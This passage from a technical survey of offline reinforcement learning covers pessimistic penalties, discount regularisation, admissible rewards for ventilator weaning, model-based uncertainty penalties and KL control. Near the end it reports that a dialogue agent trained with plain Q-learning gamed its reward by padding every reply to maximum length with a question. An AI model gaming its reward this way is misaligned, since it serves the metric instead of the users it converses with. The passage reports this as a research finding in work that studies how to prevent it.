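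Geng and colleagues set *h* to the discounted sum of the rewards that followed in the logged trajectory. This sum involves no maximum over actions, so the agent cannot use it to select an overestimate. In the example of states A and B, the overestimate of 5 in B led the agent to value going from A at 4.5, against 1.5 for stopping. Every logged visit to B ended with a reward of 1, so with λ = 0.5 the target for going falls to 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5) = 2.7, which is still above 1.5. With λ = 0.9 it falls to 1.26, and the agent correctly stops. In B, however, it would still take the unfamiliar action. Blending limits how far an overestimate spreads but does not remove it, so Geng and colleagues present it as a complement to pessimism.

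In the experiments, λ never exceeded 0.1, but even λ = 0.1 has a large effect over many steps. With γ = 0.99, it lowers the discount factor to 0.891, so an overestimate ten steps ahead contributes 32% of its size instead of 90%.

The price is a bias towards the behaviour policy. If the people or programs behind the log usually wasted a good state, the logged returns understate what a better policy could get from it. Geng and colleagues prove, for problems small enough for a table, that the bias is at most

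$$\frac{\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma} \times \text{average of } \left[V^*(s') - V^\mu(s')\right]$$

where $V^*$ is the value under the best policy, $V^\mu$ the value under the behaviour policy, and the average runs over logged states that the best policy visits. For an expert's log the bias is zero. They therefore let λ vary, with more blending on trajectories that had higher returns. Of the three schemes they tried, ranking the trajectories by return worked best most often, in 46 of 108 combinations of dataset and algorithm, against 32 for a constant λ.

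Blending by rank improved scores by 9% on average over 27 benchmark datasets and four offline algorithms that already used some form of pessimism. The gain averaged 16% for conservative Q-learning, 9% for implicit Q-learning and 2% for ATAC. Some datasets gained more than 50%, mostly where the original algorithm had done badly, and some expert datasets lost slightly. These are averages of relative gains, so a dataset with a low starting score can have a large effect on them. The team chose the maximum λ for each algorithm by its scores across all the datasets, which required running policies in the simulators.

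Lowering the discount factor without adding the heuristic shrank the gain for conservative Q-learning to 4%, and the other two algorithms did 4% and 2% worse than with no change. A lower discount factor alone counts part of the future reward as zero, which underestimates the value of good states even in an expert's log.

A heuristic can be useful without being accurate. Cheng and colleagues show this in a chain of ten states, where the best policy always moves right but a short-sighted agent prefers a small reward on the left. The values of a random policy made a good heuristic and those of the short-sighted policy made a bad one, even though the random policy earned less from the starting state. The random policy's values rose and fell along the chain in the same pattern as the true values, and adding a constant to a heuristic makes no difference. In Cheng and colleagues' online method,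 the agent relies on the heuristic less as it gathers experience, so the bias eventually disappears, whereas in a batch method the bias the developer chose stays in the policy.

### Planning over a shorter horizon

Lowering the discount factor alone is easier to analyse when there is more data per state-action pair, and in some cases it clearly helps. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that plans exactly in an empirical MDP with a discount factor γ but is evaluated under the true discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The paper treats γ as a control on how many policies the agent can choose from. For fixed rewards and barring ties, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be best at γ = 0. As γ rises, more policies become best under some set of transition probabilities. With ten states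 and two actions, this is true of at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is close enough to 1.

If the log holds *n* transitions for every state-action pair and the rewards are known and lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

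where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that can be best at γ. The first term is the bias from looking less far ahead, and it vanishes at γ = $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second comes from errors in the estimated transitions. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the best γ should rise as the log grows.

The bound explains this direction better than it predicts actual losses. With rewards up to 1 and a true discount factor of 0.99, a policy's loss cannot exceed 100. For ten states, two actions and 95% confidence, counting all 1,024 policies, the bound falls below 100 only with about 270,000 transitions per state-action pair at γ = 0.99, compared with about 2,700 at γ = 0.9.

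Jiang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with far less data. They simulated 1,000 random problems of this size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 ten-step trajectories. The best discount factor γ rose with the number of trajectories but on average stayed well below 0.99, even with 50. Choosing γ by splitting the log into three parts and testing on each in turn came close to the best fixed value for every log size, although small validation sets give biased estimates of a policy's value.

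A shorter horizon does not reduce noise in immediate rewards. At γ = 0, the traffic controller still chooses switching, which has a single lucky reward of 9, over holding, which has a well-tested reward of 4.

### Where a lower discount factor regularises the wrong pairs

Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, put a lower discount factor in the same form as two other methods. Each replaces the estimated transition probabilities $\hat T$ with a weighted average

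$$(1-\epsilon)\hat T + \epsilon\, T_{\text{reg}}$$

and they differ in the second matrix:

| Method | $T_{\text{reg}}$ | Where the team expected it to help |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | Every next state is equally likely | States with many connections |
| Lower discount factor $\gamma_p$ | All zeros, as if the episode ended | Small rewards nearby and large ones far away |
| Planning for occasional random actions | The average of $\hat T$ over all actions | Problems with a catastrophic outcome |

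For the discount factor, ε = (γ − $\gamma_p$)/γ. Lowering the discount factor from γ = 0.99 to $\gamma_p$ = 0.9 makes the agent plan as if each step had about a 9% additional chance of being the last.

The experiments used one small problem of each type: a densely connected grid, a walk along a cliff with a reward of −100 for falling, and a corridor with a reward of 0.1 at one end and 1 at the other. When the behaviour policy chose actions at random, each method did best on the problem where it was expected to, though only slightly on the grid. As more of the logged actions came from the best policy, the ranking of methods changed on the cliff, and none of the regularisation methods helped in the corridor. More accurate transition probabilities did not consistently lead to better policies.

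Uneven logs produced no clear pattern in that study, but later work found a specific problem with them. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, proved that a lower discount factor gives the same best policy as averaging every state-action pair's transition probabilities with the same fixed distribution over next states, whatever that distribution is. The averaging adds the same expected future value to every action in every state. This is equivalent to adding a constant to every reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged for the same reason that a constant potential does.

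The estimate produced by such averaging can also come from a Bayesian prior, which acts like a number of imaginary transitions added to the log. The number that matches a lower discount factor is

$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma_p}{\gamma_p} \times \text{number of real transitions from that pair}$$

With γ = 0.99 and $\gamma_p$ = 0.9, each action gets 0.1 imaginary transitions per logged transition. At the junction, holding has 200 logged transitions and gets 20 imaginary ones, while switching has 1 logged transition and gets 0.1 imaginary ones. The well-tested action therefore gets the stronger prior, although the poorly tested action needs it more. If both got 20 imaginary transitions, the prior would make up 9% of the estimate for holding and 95% of the estimate for switching.

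*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) reports a related weakness in agents that learn values by bootstrapping, without estimating transitions. For these agents, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to penalising the squares of the estimated values, and it helped less when the data covered the states very unevenly.

In the 2023 experiments, a uniform prior of fixed strength did better than a lower discount factor across the environments tested. Rathnam and colleagues also derived a separate weight for each pair, chosen to minimise the expected error in its transition probabilities:

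$$\epsilon^* = \frac{K}{K+c}, \qquad K = \frac{\sum_{s'} T(s')\left(1-T(s')\right)}{\sum_{s'}\left(\tfrac{1}{N}-T(s')\right)^2}$$

Here *c* is the number of transitions logged for the pair, *N* is the number of states, and *T* is the pair's true transition probabilities. The weight falls as data accumulate and has no parameter to tune. Using it reduced losses in small problems and in a simulator of cancer treatment.

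But the formula needs the true probabilities, and a developer has only estimates. If a state-action pair occurs only once in the log, the raw estimate gives one next state a probability of 1. Then *K* is 0 and the pair gets no regularisation, so the method needs a better estimate where data are scarcest. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to continuous states and to agents that learn values directly. It shows that, for these agents, a lower discount factor acts like an assumption that the values of all state-action pairs are closer together than the data imply.

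### Admissible rewards

In medicine, the right reward is often uncertain, which leaves room to choose among candidates. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019) rules out rewards that would lead the agent too far from the logged data. The reward is a weighted sum of a few features, and a set of weights is admissible if the policy it produces meets two conditions. The policy's estimated value must lie within a chosen factor of the value of the clinicians' behaviour. A lower confidence limit on the policy's value must be close to the estimate, so that the logged data support a firm evaluation.

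The designer proposes weights, and the algorithm trains a policy with them and tests both conditions. If the policy fails, the algorithm looks for the nearest weights that satisfy the constraints found so far. It repeats this with small random changes and averages the results. In a simulator of HIV treatment, the algorithm started from three weights of equal size and arrived at sizes of 0.11, 0.57 and 0.32. The weights in the reward behind the logged behaviour had sizes of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4.

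The medical application was deciding when to take intensive-care patients off a ventilator. Taking a patient off too early can force doctors to reinsert the breathing tube, while waiting too long raises the risk of infection. The data were 6,883 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, with 3,000 for training and the rest for testing. The reward had separate penalties for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, reinsertion of the tube, and abnormal vital signs off the ventilator.

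The team used effective sample size to measure how well the log supported each policy. This is the number of equally weighted trajectories that would be about as informative as the logged trajectories with their unequal importance sampling weights.

| Penalties in the initial reward | Effective sample size before the search | Effective sample size after it | Final weights (time, tube, vital signs) |
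|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the ventilator only | 2.0 | 13.3 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 |
| Reinserting the tube only | 24.6 | 32.7 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 |
| Abnormal vital signs only | 113.1 | 119.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 |

The effective sample size rose every time, most sharply for the reward that had penalised only time on the ventilator, but 13 trajectories are still too few to judge a treatment policy. A larger effective sample means only that the policy acts more like the clinicians, and the experiment did not estimate whether patients would do better. Clinicians tend to keep patients on ventilators longer than necessary, and the admissible weights clustered around the penalty for abnormal vital signs, which favours the same caution. The records cover only patients the hospital successfully discharged, so they contain no case of a patient dying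 after coming off the ventilator.

The third row also shows that searching for rewards that suit the logged data can distort the original purpose. Its final weight for reinserting the tube is −0.06, which turns the penalty into a small bonus for an outcome doctors try to avoid.

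## Reward penalties where data are scarce

Prasad and colleagues kept their treatment policies close to the data by reweighting the reward. A more direct method keeps the original reward and subtracts a penalty for each action, with larger penalties for actions that have less data in the log. If every penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimate it applies to, the agent can no longer overrate a policy. Choosing the size of the penalties is difficult because those large enough to prove this guarantee have often been too large to be useful.

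### Penalties from counts

In the log of eleven options, one option averaged 0.6 over 100 trials, while the other ten had only two trials each, so at least one of them had probably succeeded both times. Suppose the agent subtracts κ/√n from the average of an option with *n* trials. It chooses the well-tested option over one with two successes if

$$0.6 - \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{100}} > 1 - \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{2}}$$

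which holds once κ exceeds about 0.66. Xiao and colleagues' pessimistic rule corresponds to κ = 1.

Options that really are better get the same penalty. If one of the ten has a true mean of 0.9, it succeeds in both trials 81% of the time, but even then an agent with κ = 0.7 rejects it, which loses 0.3 in expected reward per choice. With this κ, an option that averages 0.9 needs four trials before the agent chooses it.

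A standard way to set κ comes from Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. For *A* options and rewards whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, they use

$$\kappa = \sqrt{2\log(4A/\delta)}$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no option's penalised average exceeds its true mean. For eleven options and 95% confidence, κ is about 3.7. Rewards of 0 or 1 vary at most half as much, so a κ of 1.8 is enough for them. With that κ, an option averaging 0.9 still needs 15 trials to beat the well-tested one.

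Collecting more data on the better option does not remove the need for a penalty. Chen and colleagues give an example with two options whose mean rewards are 1 and 0. The log contains one trial of the worse option, and the rest are of the better one. An agent that picks the option with the higher average reward in the log has an expected loss of at least 0.075, however long the log. In a very long log the expected loss is about 0.16, because the trial of the worse option has a 16% chance of giving a reward above 1.

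### The reward-adjusted MDP

In a problem with many steps, a rarely logged action can also mislead the agent about which state comes next. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, turn this uncertainty into a reward penalty. They assume that the agent knows the rewards, which lie between −R_max and R_max, and estimates the transition probabilities from the log. Let *e(s,a)* be an upper bound on the error in those probabilities, measured by adding up the absolute errors over all next states. With *n* logged transitions for the pair, they show that the following bound holds for every pair at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

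$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

Their reward-adjusted MDP keeps the estimated transitions and changes the reward to

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,e(s,a)$$

The penalty has this form because every state's value lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ). If the transition probabilities are off by *e* in total, the average value of the next state is off by at most *e* times R_max/(1 − γ), and discounting multiplies this error by γ. The penalty at each step therefore removes at least as much value as the wrong transitions could have added, so a policy's total return in the adjusted problem is a lower bound on its true return.

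The bound holds for all policies together, so even the policy with the highest estimate is not overrated.

Petrik and colleagues use the bound to decide whether to replace a policy already in use, which they call the baseline. Their algorithm finds the best policy in the adjusted problem and uses its return there as a lower bound on its true return. It then computes the highest return the baseline could have in any environment consistent with the error bounds. If the lower bound exceeds this value, the algorithm selects the new policy, and otherwise it keeps the baseline. As long as the error bounds hold, the selected policy is at least as good as the baseline.

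This test is very strict. Petrik and colleagues describe a problem in which the baseline earns either 10 or −10, depending on what happens in one poorly understood state, and the best policy earns 1 more in both cases. The best policy's lowest possible return is −9 and the baseline's highest is 10, so the algorithm rejects a policy that is sure to be better, and it would reject even the baseline if it were tested against itself.

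The penalty is also large. At the junction, with two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a largest possible reward of 9, the 95% penalty for holding the green light is about 19 per cycle, even though that action appears 200 times in the log. Reducing the penalty to 1 would take about 76,000 observations. Petrik and colleagues explain that the formula allows for the worst case, in which the most valuable possible state can always be reached and a wrong transition can lose it.

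They prefer to compare the two policies within the same environment and maximise the smallest improvement across all plausible environments. This is NP-hard, so they approximate it by assuming that the transitions for the baseline's own actions are known exactly, which is reasonable if the baseline produced the log. They tested the methods on a simulated website with 36 states and on a problem of trading electricity with a battery. The approximation did best in most cases, and the reward-adjusted method could be "extremely conservative". Planning with the estimated model and no penalty sometimes did much worse than the baseline, especially with few samples.

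### A constant that works only in a narrow range

Developers who find the theoretical penalty too large usually keep its form and tune the constant. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) did this in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, using a five-by-five grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for getting from one corner to the opposite one. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline has a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They calculated that the theoretical penalty would be about 100/√n. They replaced the 100 with κ, tried 21 values from 0.0001 to 100, and repeated the procedure on 100,000 randomly generated logs.

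Only values near κ = 0.003 worked well. At 0.002 or less, the agent did about the same as with no penalty. At 0.004 or more, it stayed away from the goal, apparently keeping to the middle of the grid, where the log has the most data. The theoretical constant was more than 30,000 times too large.

The upper end of this range is hard to reconcile with the printed formula. With κ = 0.004, a pair that occurs once in the log receives a penalty of 0.004. At the discount factor of 0.95 used in these tests, an endless series of such penalties adds up to only 0.08. Following the baseline would still yield a return of about 0.3, so a planner that used the formula exactly should still head for the goal. The software may have penalised rare pairs more heavily than the formula implies, and the exact thresholds may not carry over to other implementations.

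At κ = 0.003, the worst 1% of runs with small logs fell below the baseline, which the average result does not show. When a random policy produced the log, the penalty gave no improvement over planning without one. In randomly generated problems with 50 states, the method did well when the baseline was poor but was often unsafe when the baseline was good. Laroche and colleagues then tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using a neural network and approximate counts based on the distance between states. None of the κ values they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1, brought the agent close to the baseline.

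All these results are for the algorithm without its fallback, which returns the baseline when the test that Petrik and colleagues require fails. In the grid and the random problems, that test failed every time, so the complete algorithm would always have returned the baseline.

Laroche and colleagues' own method uses counts without a penalty. For any state-action pair with fewer than a chosen number of observations, the new policy takes the action with the same probability as the baseline. The method optimises only the remaining probabilities. A variant may also take the rarely observed actions less often than the baseline does. In the grid, the variant matched the penalised method's best average, and even its worst runs performed better than the baseline. The method requires knowing the baseline policy, but a hospital, for example, may not be able to specify how its doctors make decisions.

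### What pessimism guarantees

Later theory gets by with smaller penalties. Petrik and colleagues' formula covers every value function that the wrong transitions could affect, but an agent needs protection only for the values it is computing. Jin, Yang and Wang, in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021), and other researchers at about the same time put the penalty inside the Bellman backup. In Chen and colleagues' version, for rewards between 0 and 1, the update is

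$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{s'}[V(s')] - b(s,a),\; 0\right\}$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average over next states in the log and *V* is the value of the best action in each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the penalty is

$$b(s,a) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of } V(s')}{n}} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,n}$$

If an action has always led to states of about the same value, the first term is close to zero and the penalty falls quickly with more data. It falls more slowly for an action that sometimes leads to a very good state and sometimes to a very bad one.

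The main guarantee follows in two steps. First, if *b* covers the estimation error, the final estimates never exceed the true values of the policy that the agent ends up with. Second, take any action that the best policy would choose. Its estimate can be too low by at most 2*b*, once because the data may have understated its value and once because of the penalty itself, plus the discounted shortfall in the next state. Following the best policy from state to state and adding up these shortfalls gives

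$$V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma} \times \text{average of } b(s,a) \text{ over the best policy's visits}$$

Only the log's coverage of the best policy matters, as in the bandit bound of twice the best option's margin. The argument also works with any other policy in place of the best one, so if the log covers a fairly good policy but not the best, the agent should do nearly as well as the fairly good one.

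To turn this into a number of samples, let C* be the coverage ratio for the best policy, measured in the same way as Jiang and Xie's. With *S* states, Chen and colleagues prove that the agent comes within ε of the best policy if the log has on the order of

$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions, again leaving out logarithms. For ten states, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and a ratio of 2, that is 80,000 transitions times an unknown constant. They also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can manage with fewer in the worst case, and the agent does not need to know C* in advance.

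The number of actions, *A*, does not appear in this formula. If a developer could sample every state-action pair equally from a simulator, *A* would replace C*. With 20 actions and a C* of 2, a near-expert's log is therefore about ten times as efficient as the simulator, because few of the log's transitions involve actions that a good policy avoids.

The proof assumes known rewards, independently drawn transitions and a set of states small enough to list in a table. It gives no guarantee when C* is infinite.

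### Penalties when no state occurs twice

In a log of a robot's movements, hardly any state occurs twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. Researchers have therefore replaced counts with measures of uncertainty from neural networks. In one family of methods, they train several networks on the log to predict the next state and the reward. The agent then trains on both logged transitions and sequences of predicted ones, called rollouts.

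Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in *MOPO* (2020). The agent optimises

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and *u* measures uncertainty. The theory closely follows the reward-adjusted MDP. If λ*u* is at least as large as the effect of the model's errors on the value of the next state, the penalised return is a lower bound on the true one. In the practical algorithm, *u* is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts for its own output. Many later methods use the disagreement among the networks instead. If $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_N$ are their average predictions, the penalty is λ times the standard deviation of $\mu_1(s,a), \dots, \mu_N(s,a)$.

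*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off in place of a graded penalty. If $f_1, \dots, f_N$ are the networks' predictions of the next state, the rule is

$$\max_{i,j}\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert > \text{threshold} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{next state} = \text{HALT}, \text{ with reward } -\kappa$$

The HALT state is absorbing: the agent cannot leave it. Below the threshold, the agent treats the predictions as accurate. The developers reported the best score in 12 of 20 combinations of simulated robot and log, compared with 5 for the best earlier algorithm.

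Both methods depend on the model to produce transitions for actions that nobody logged. Without a model, subtracting a penalty from the logged rewards would fail in the example of states A and B for the same reason as clipping: the unfamiliar action, which the network values at 5, has no logged reward to change. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2022) dealt with this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*. Agents that learn by interaction often receive a bonus *b* for novelty, so that they try unfamiliar actions. An offline agent can subtract the same bonus, and the training target becomes

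$$r + \gamma\left[Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\right]$$

where *a′* is the policy's action in the next state. The policy also takes the bonus into account when it chooses actions. If *b* is 6 for the unfamiliar action and 0 for the familiar one, their penalised values in B are −1 and 1. The target for going from A falls from 4.5 to 0.9, and the agent correctly stops for 1.5.

The bonus comes from a network trained to compress and reconstruct logged actions, given the state. The network's reconstruction error is small for actions like those in the log and tends to be larger for others. The resulting agent was competitive with the best methods of the time on simulated walking and manipulation tasks.

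They had less success with random network distillation, a popular bonus for exploration. It trains one network to copy the outputs of another that has fixed random weights:

$$b(s,a) = \lVert f_{\text{trained}}(s,a) - f_{\text{random}}(s,a)\rVert^2$$

Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of another that is random and fixed. The copy is accurate only near the training data, so a large error should indicate novelty. Rezaeifar and colleagues concluded that the error did not distinguish logged from unlogged actions well enough. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) found that it did, but that the policy network could not find actions with a low error when the state and action entered the networks in the usual way. After they changed how the two inputs combine, their agent scored about as well as methods that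 need many networks.

### Is the uncertainty estimate good enough?

The lower bound for these penalties holds only if the uncertainty estimate is large wherever the model is wrong, and neural networks do not guarantee this. Networks trained on the same log can make the same mistake, so the disagreement between them can be small even where they are wrong. A network's predicted standard deviation also reflects randomness in the environment, so it can be large for a well-logged action with variable results. It can also be small for an action that is missing from the log.

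Tests of these estimates have given mixed results. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained reward models on a log that covered only one of two options. The models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the missing option, as they should. On a log from a simulated running robot, this disagreement ranked the predictions fairly well by their error, with a rank correlation of 0.80. That may be enough for a cut-off like MOReL's, but a penalty subtracted from the reward must also be on the right scale, which λ has to set.

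A second criticism challenges the idea that the penalty helps mainly by countering model error. Because prediction errors build up with each step, most model-based methods stop their rollouts early, often after about five steps, and use an estimated value for everything afterwards. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics. If model error were the main problem, performance should have improved. Instead, existing methods failed completely.

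They traced the failure to states that the agent can reach only on the last step of a rollout. Training uses the estimated values of these states as targets but never updates them, because no rollout continues from there. Their values can therefore be as wrong as the value of the unfamiliar action in B, and bootstrapping spreads the error in the same way. With perfect dynamics there is no disagreement to penalise, so nothing lowers the overestimates. The usual penalty may have worked partly because it happens to lower the values of hard-to-reach states. If so, a more accurate model could make an agent trained with that penalty perform worse.

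### Learning without a penalty

Ni and colleagues, who first posted their paper in December 2025, drew a more radical conclusion. If short rollouts cause much of the overestimation, long ones might make the penalty unnecessary. For a rollout of *H* steps, the training target is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q(\text{state and action after } H \text{ steps})$$

With γ = 0.99, the estimated value at the end has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.08 after 256. An overestimate after 256 steps therefore does little harm if the predicted rewards along the way are fairly accurate.

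Their method, NEUBAY, also changes the objective. A conservative agent maximises its return in the worst model that fits the logged data, or in a softened version of that case, whereas a Bayesian agent maximises its average return over all plausible models, weighted by their probability. Ni and colleagues approximate this average with 100 networks. Each rollout uses one network throughout, and the agent remembers what has happened so far so that it can learn to infer which environment it is in.

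Suppose an agent chooses 100 times per episode between a familiar option with a mean reward of 0.5 and an option absent from the logged data. A sufficiently penalised agent always takes the familiar option and averages 0.5. Another agent tries the unlogged option ten times and keeps it only if it succeeds at least eight times. This agent averages about 0.87 if the unlogged option's true mean is 0.9, and about 0.46 if it is 0.1. Ni and colleagues found the same asymmetry between a large possible gain and a small possible loss in their experiments with two options. The gain depends on new evidence that the agent collects while in use, so this approach requires a setting where ten bad choices are tolerable.

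The rollouts still have to end before the predictions become useless. NEUBAY stops a rollout when the networks' predictions differ more than they do on any logged pair. It also uses layer normalisation in the models, which slows the build-up of errors. On most tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps.

Ni and colleagues compared published and new results on D4RL, a standard collection of offline benchmarks. Its twelve locomotion logs record simulated robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, whose behaviour ranges from random to a mixture of mediocre and expert. The table includes MoMo, a model-based form of anti-exploration, and VIPO, a conservative method that also trains its model to be consistent with values learned directly from the log. A score of 100 is expert performance.

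| Method | Average over 12 logs | Hopper, medium log | Walker2d, random log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 61.6 | 61.9 | 5.4 |
| MOPO | 70.3 | 62.8 | 7.4 |
| MoMo | 80.9 | 110.8 | 26.8 |
| VIPO | 83.6 | 107.7 | 20.0 |
| NEUBAY | 80.1 | 54.2 | 34.1 |

An agent without a reward penalty can evidently come close to the best explicitly conservative methods. NEUBAY did not beat them on average, however, and the gap was wider on other benchmarks. On NeoRL, whose logs come from more predictable policies and cover fewer actions, it averaged 64.7, compared with 73.3 for VIPO. On AntMaze, a set of robot mazes, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based rival.

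NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the kind of dataset. Ni and colleagues sorted 33 datasets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets. Among medium-quality datasets, it was among the best on 5 of the 7 with moderate coverage but only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. This fits fairly well with Xiao and colleagues' simulations, in which pessimism did better when the dataset favoured good options.

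To see which parts of NEUBAY mattered, the team changed one at a time:

| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL | AntMaze, four solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| Small reward penalty, λ = 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| Large reward penalty, λ = 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |
| Rollouts stop at the top 1% of logged uncertainty | 45.1 | 36.3 | 38.4 |
| Rollouts stop at the top 10% | 22.5 | 16.7 | 32.7 |
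| No memory of earlier steps | 75.8 | 66.8 | 1.3 |

Shorter rollouts reduced performance the most on the locomotion tasks, and the estimated values in the failed runs were far above the actual returns. This supports Sims and colleagues' explanation. Memory made little difference on the same tasks, and on NeoRL the agent without it scored slightly higher. Adapting to the environment during use therefore cannot explain most of NEUBAY's success there. Long rollouts seem to have mattered more than the Bayesian objective, though the agent needed its memory in the mazes.

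Reward penalties had large effects in both directions that do not show in the averages for a small penalty. With a suitable λ, the score on the medium Hopper log rose from 54.2 to 105.8, about the level of the best conservative methods, and the score on the random Hopper log rose from 24.5 to 48.2. Each improvement needed a different λ. Heavy penalties significantly reduced performance on six of eight low-quality logs.

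NEUBAY still uses some caution. It ends a rollout if disagreement becomes unusually high, and for each dataset the team tuned the share of training data that came from logged rather than predicted transitions, up to 95%. They describe a large share of logged data as a softened regulariser. They also chose the settings by running the policies in the real environment, as the developers of competing methods commonly do, so none of the scores measures what a developer with only a log would achieve. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty.

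## Reward penalties for departing from the logged behaviour

Another family of penalties is based on how much the agent's choices differ from those of the behaviour policy, rather than on uncertainty. The penalty is small for actions that the behaviour policy often took and large for actions that it almost never took.

### From a log-ratio to a regularised return

Let π be the agent's policy and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy. The surrogate reward is

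$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

The agent loses reward for taking an action that it is more likely to choose than the behaviour policy was, and gains reward for taking one that it is less likely to choose. The average of the log-ratio over the agent's own choices in a state is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero if they match and positive otherwise.

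The penalties also add up neatly over time. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and its transitions. The starting-state and transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio:

$$\log\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Averaging over the trajectories that π produces gives, for an undiscounted episode,

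$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \tilde r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\pi_b}\right)$$

The agent therefore maximises its return minus α times the divergence between its trajectories and the behaviour policy's. If rewards are discounted, the divergence in each state is discounted by the same factor as the reward there.

For a single decision, the best policy under this objective is proportional to $\pi_b(a)\,e^{r(a)/\alpha}$. At the junction, holding averaged 4 over 200 trials and switching earned 9 in its only trial. The agent therefore switches 6% of the time if α = 2, 43% of the time if α = 1, and 99% of the time if α = 0.5.

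Unlike a count penalty, this penalty depends on the proportions of actions in the log, not on how many times each was tried. If the log were a thousand times longer with the same proportions, it would contain a thousand trials of the action being switched to, but the penalty for switching would be the same. If a state occurs only twice in the log, with a different action each time, the penalty for always choosing one of them is only 0.69α, although the log contains almost no evidence about either.

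### A chatbot trained on logged conversations

Using such a penalty is called KL control. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues brought it to batch learning in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They let people chat online with more than 40 dialogue models and logged 14,232 pairs of user input and reply. Each of the agent's actions was a single word from a vocabulary of 20,000. The agent was rewarded for asking questions and for signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, longer messages and laughter.

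Because the log was small, they measured departures from a language model already trained on other dialogue, rather than from a policy fitted to the log. They then put the trained agents online, where 90 paid workers rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities:

| Method | Overall quality | Total of five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on the log | 1.87 | 11.91 |
| Q-learning with pessimistic targets | 1.85 | 11.07 |
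| Q-learning, choosing among words sampled from the language model | 1.64 | 10.58 |
| KL control | 2.38 | 13.98 |
| KL control with a soft maximum in the backup | 2.33 | 14.67 |
| The same, with an average of several language models | 2.60 | 14.44 |

Plain Q-learning exploited the reward by producing replies that all contained a question and ran to the maximum of 30 words or symbols, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Sampling candidate words from the language model did not help, because the Q-network had drifted so far from that model that its values for realistic sentences were useless. KL control included the language model's probabilities in the values.

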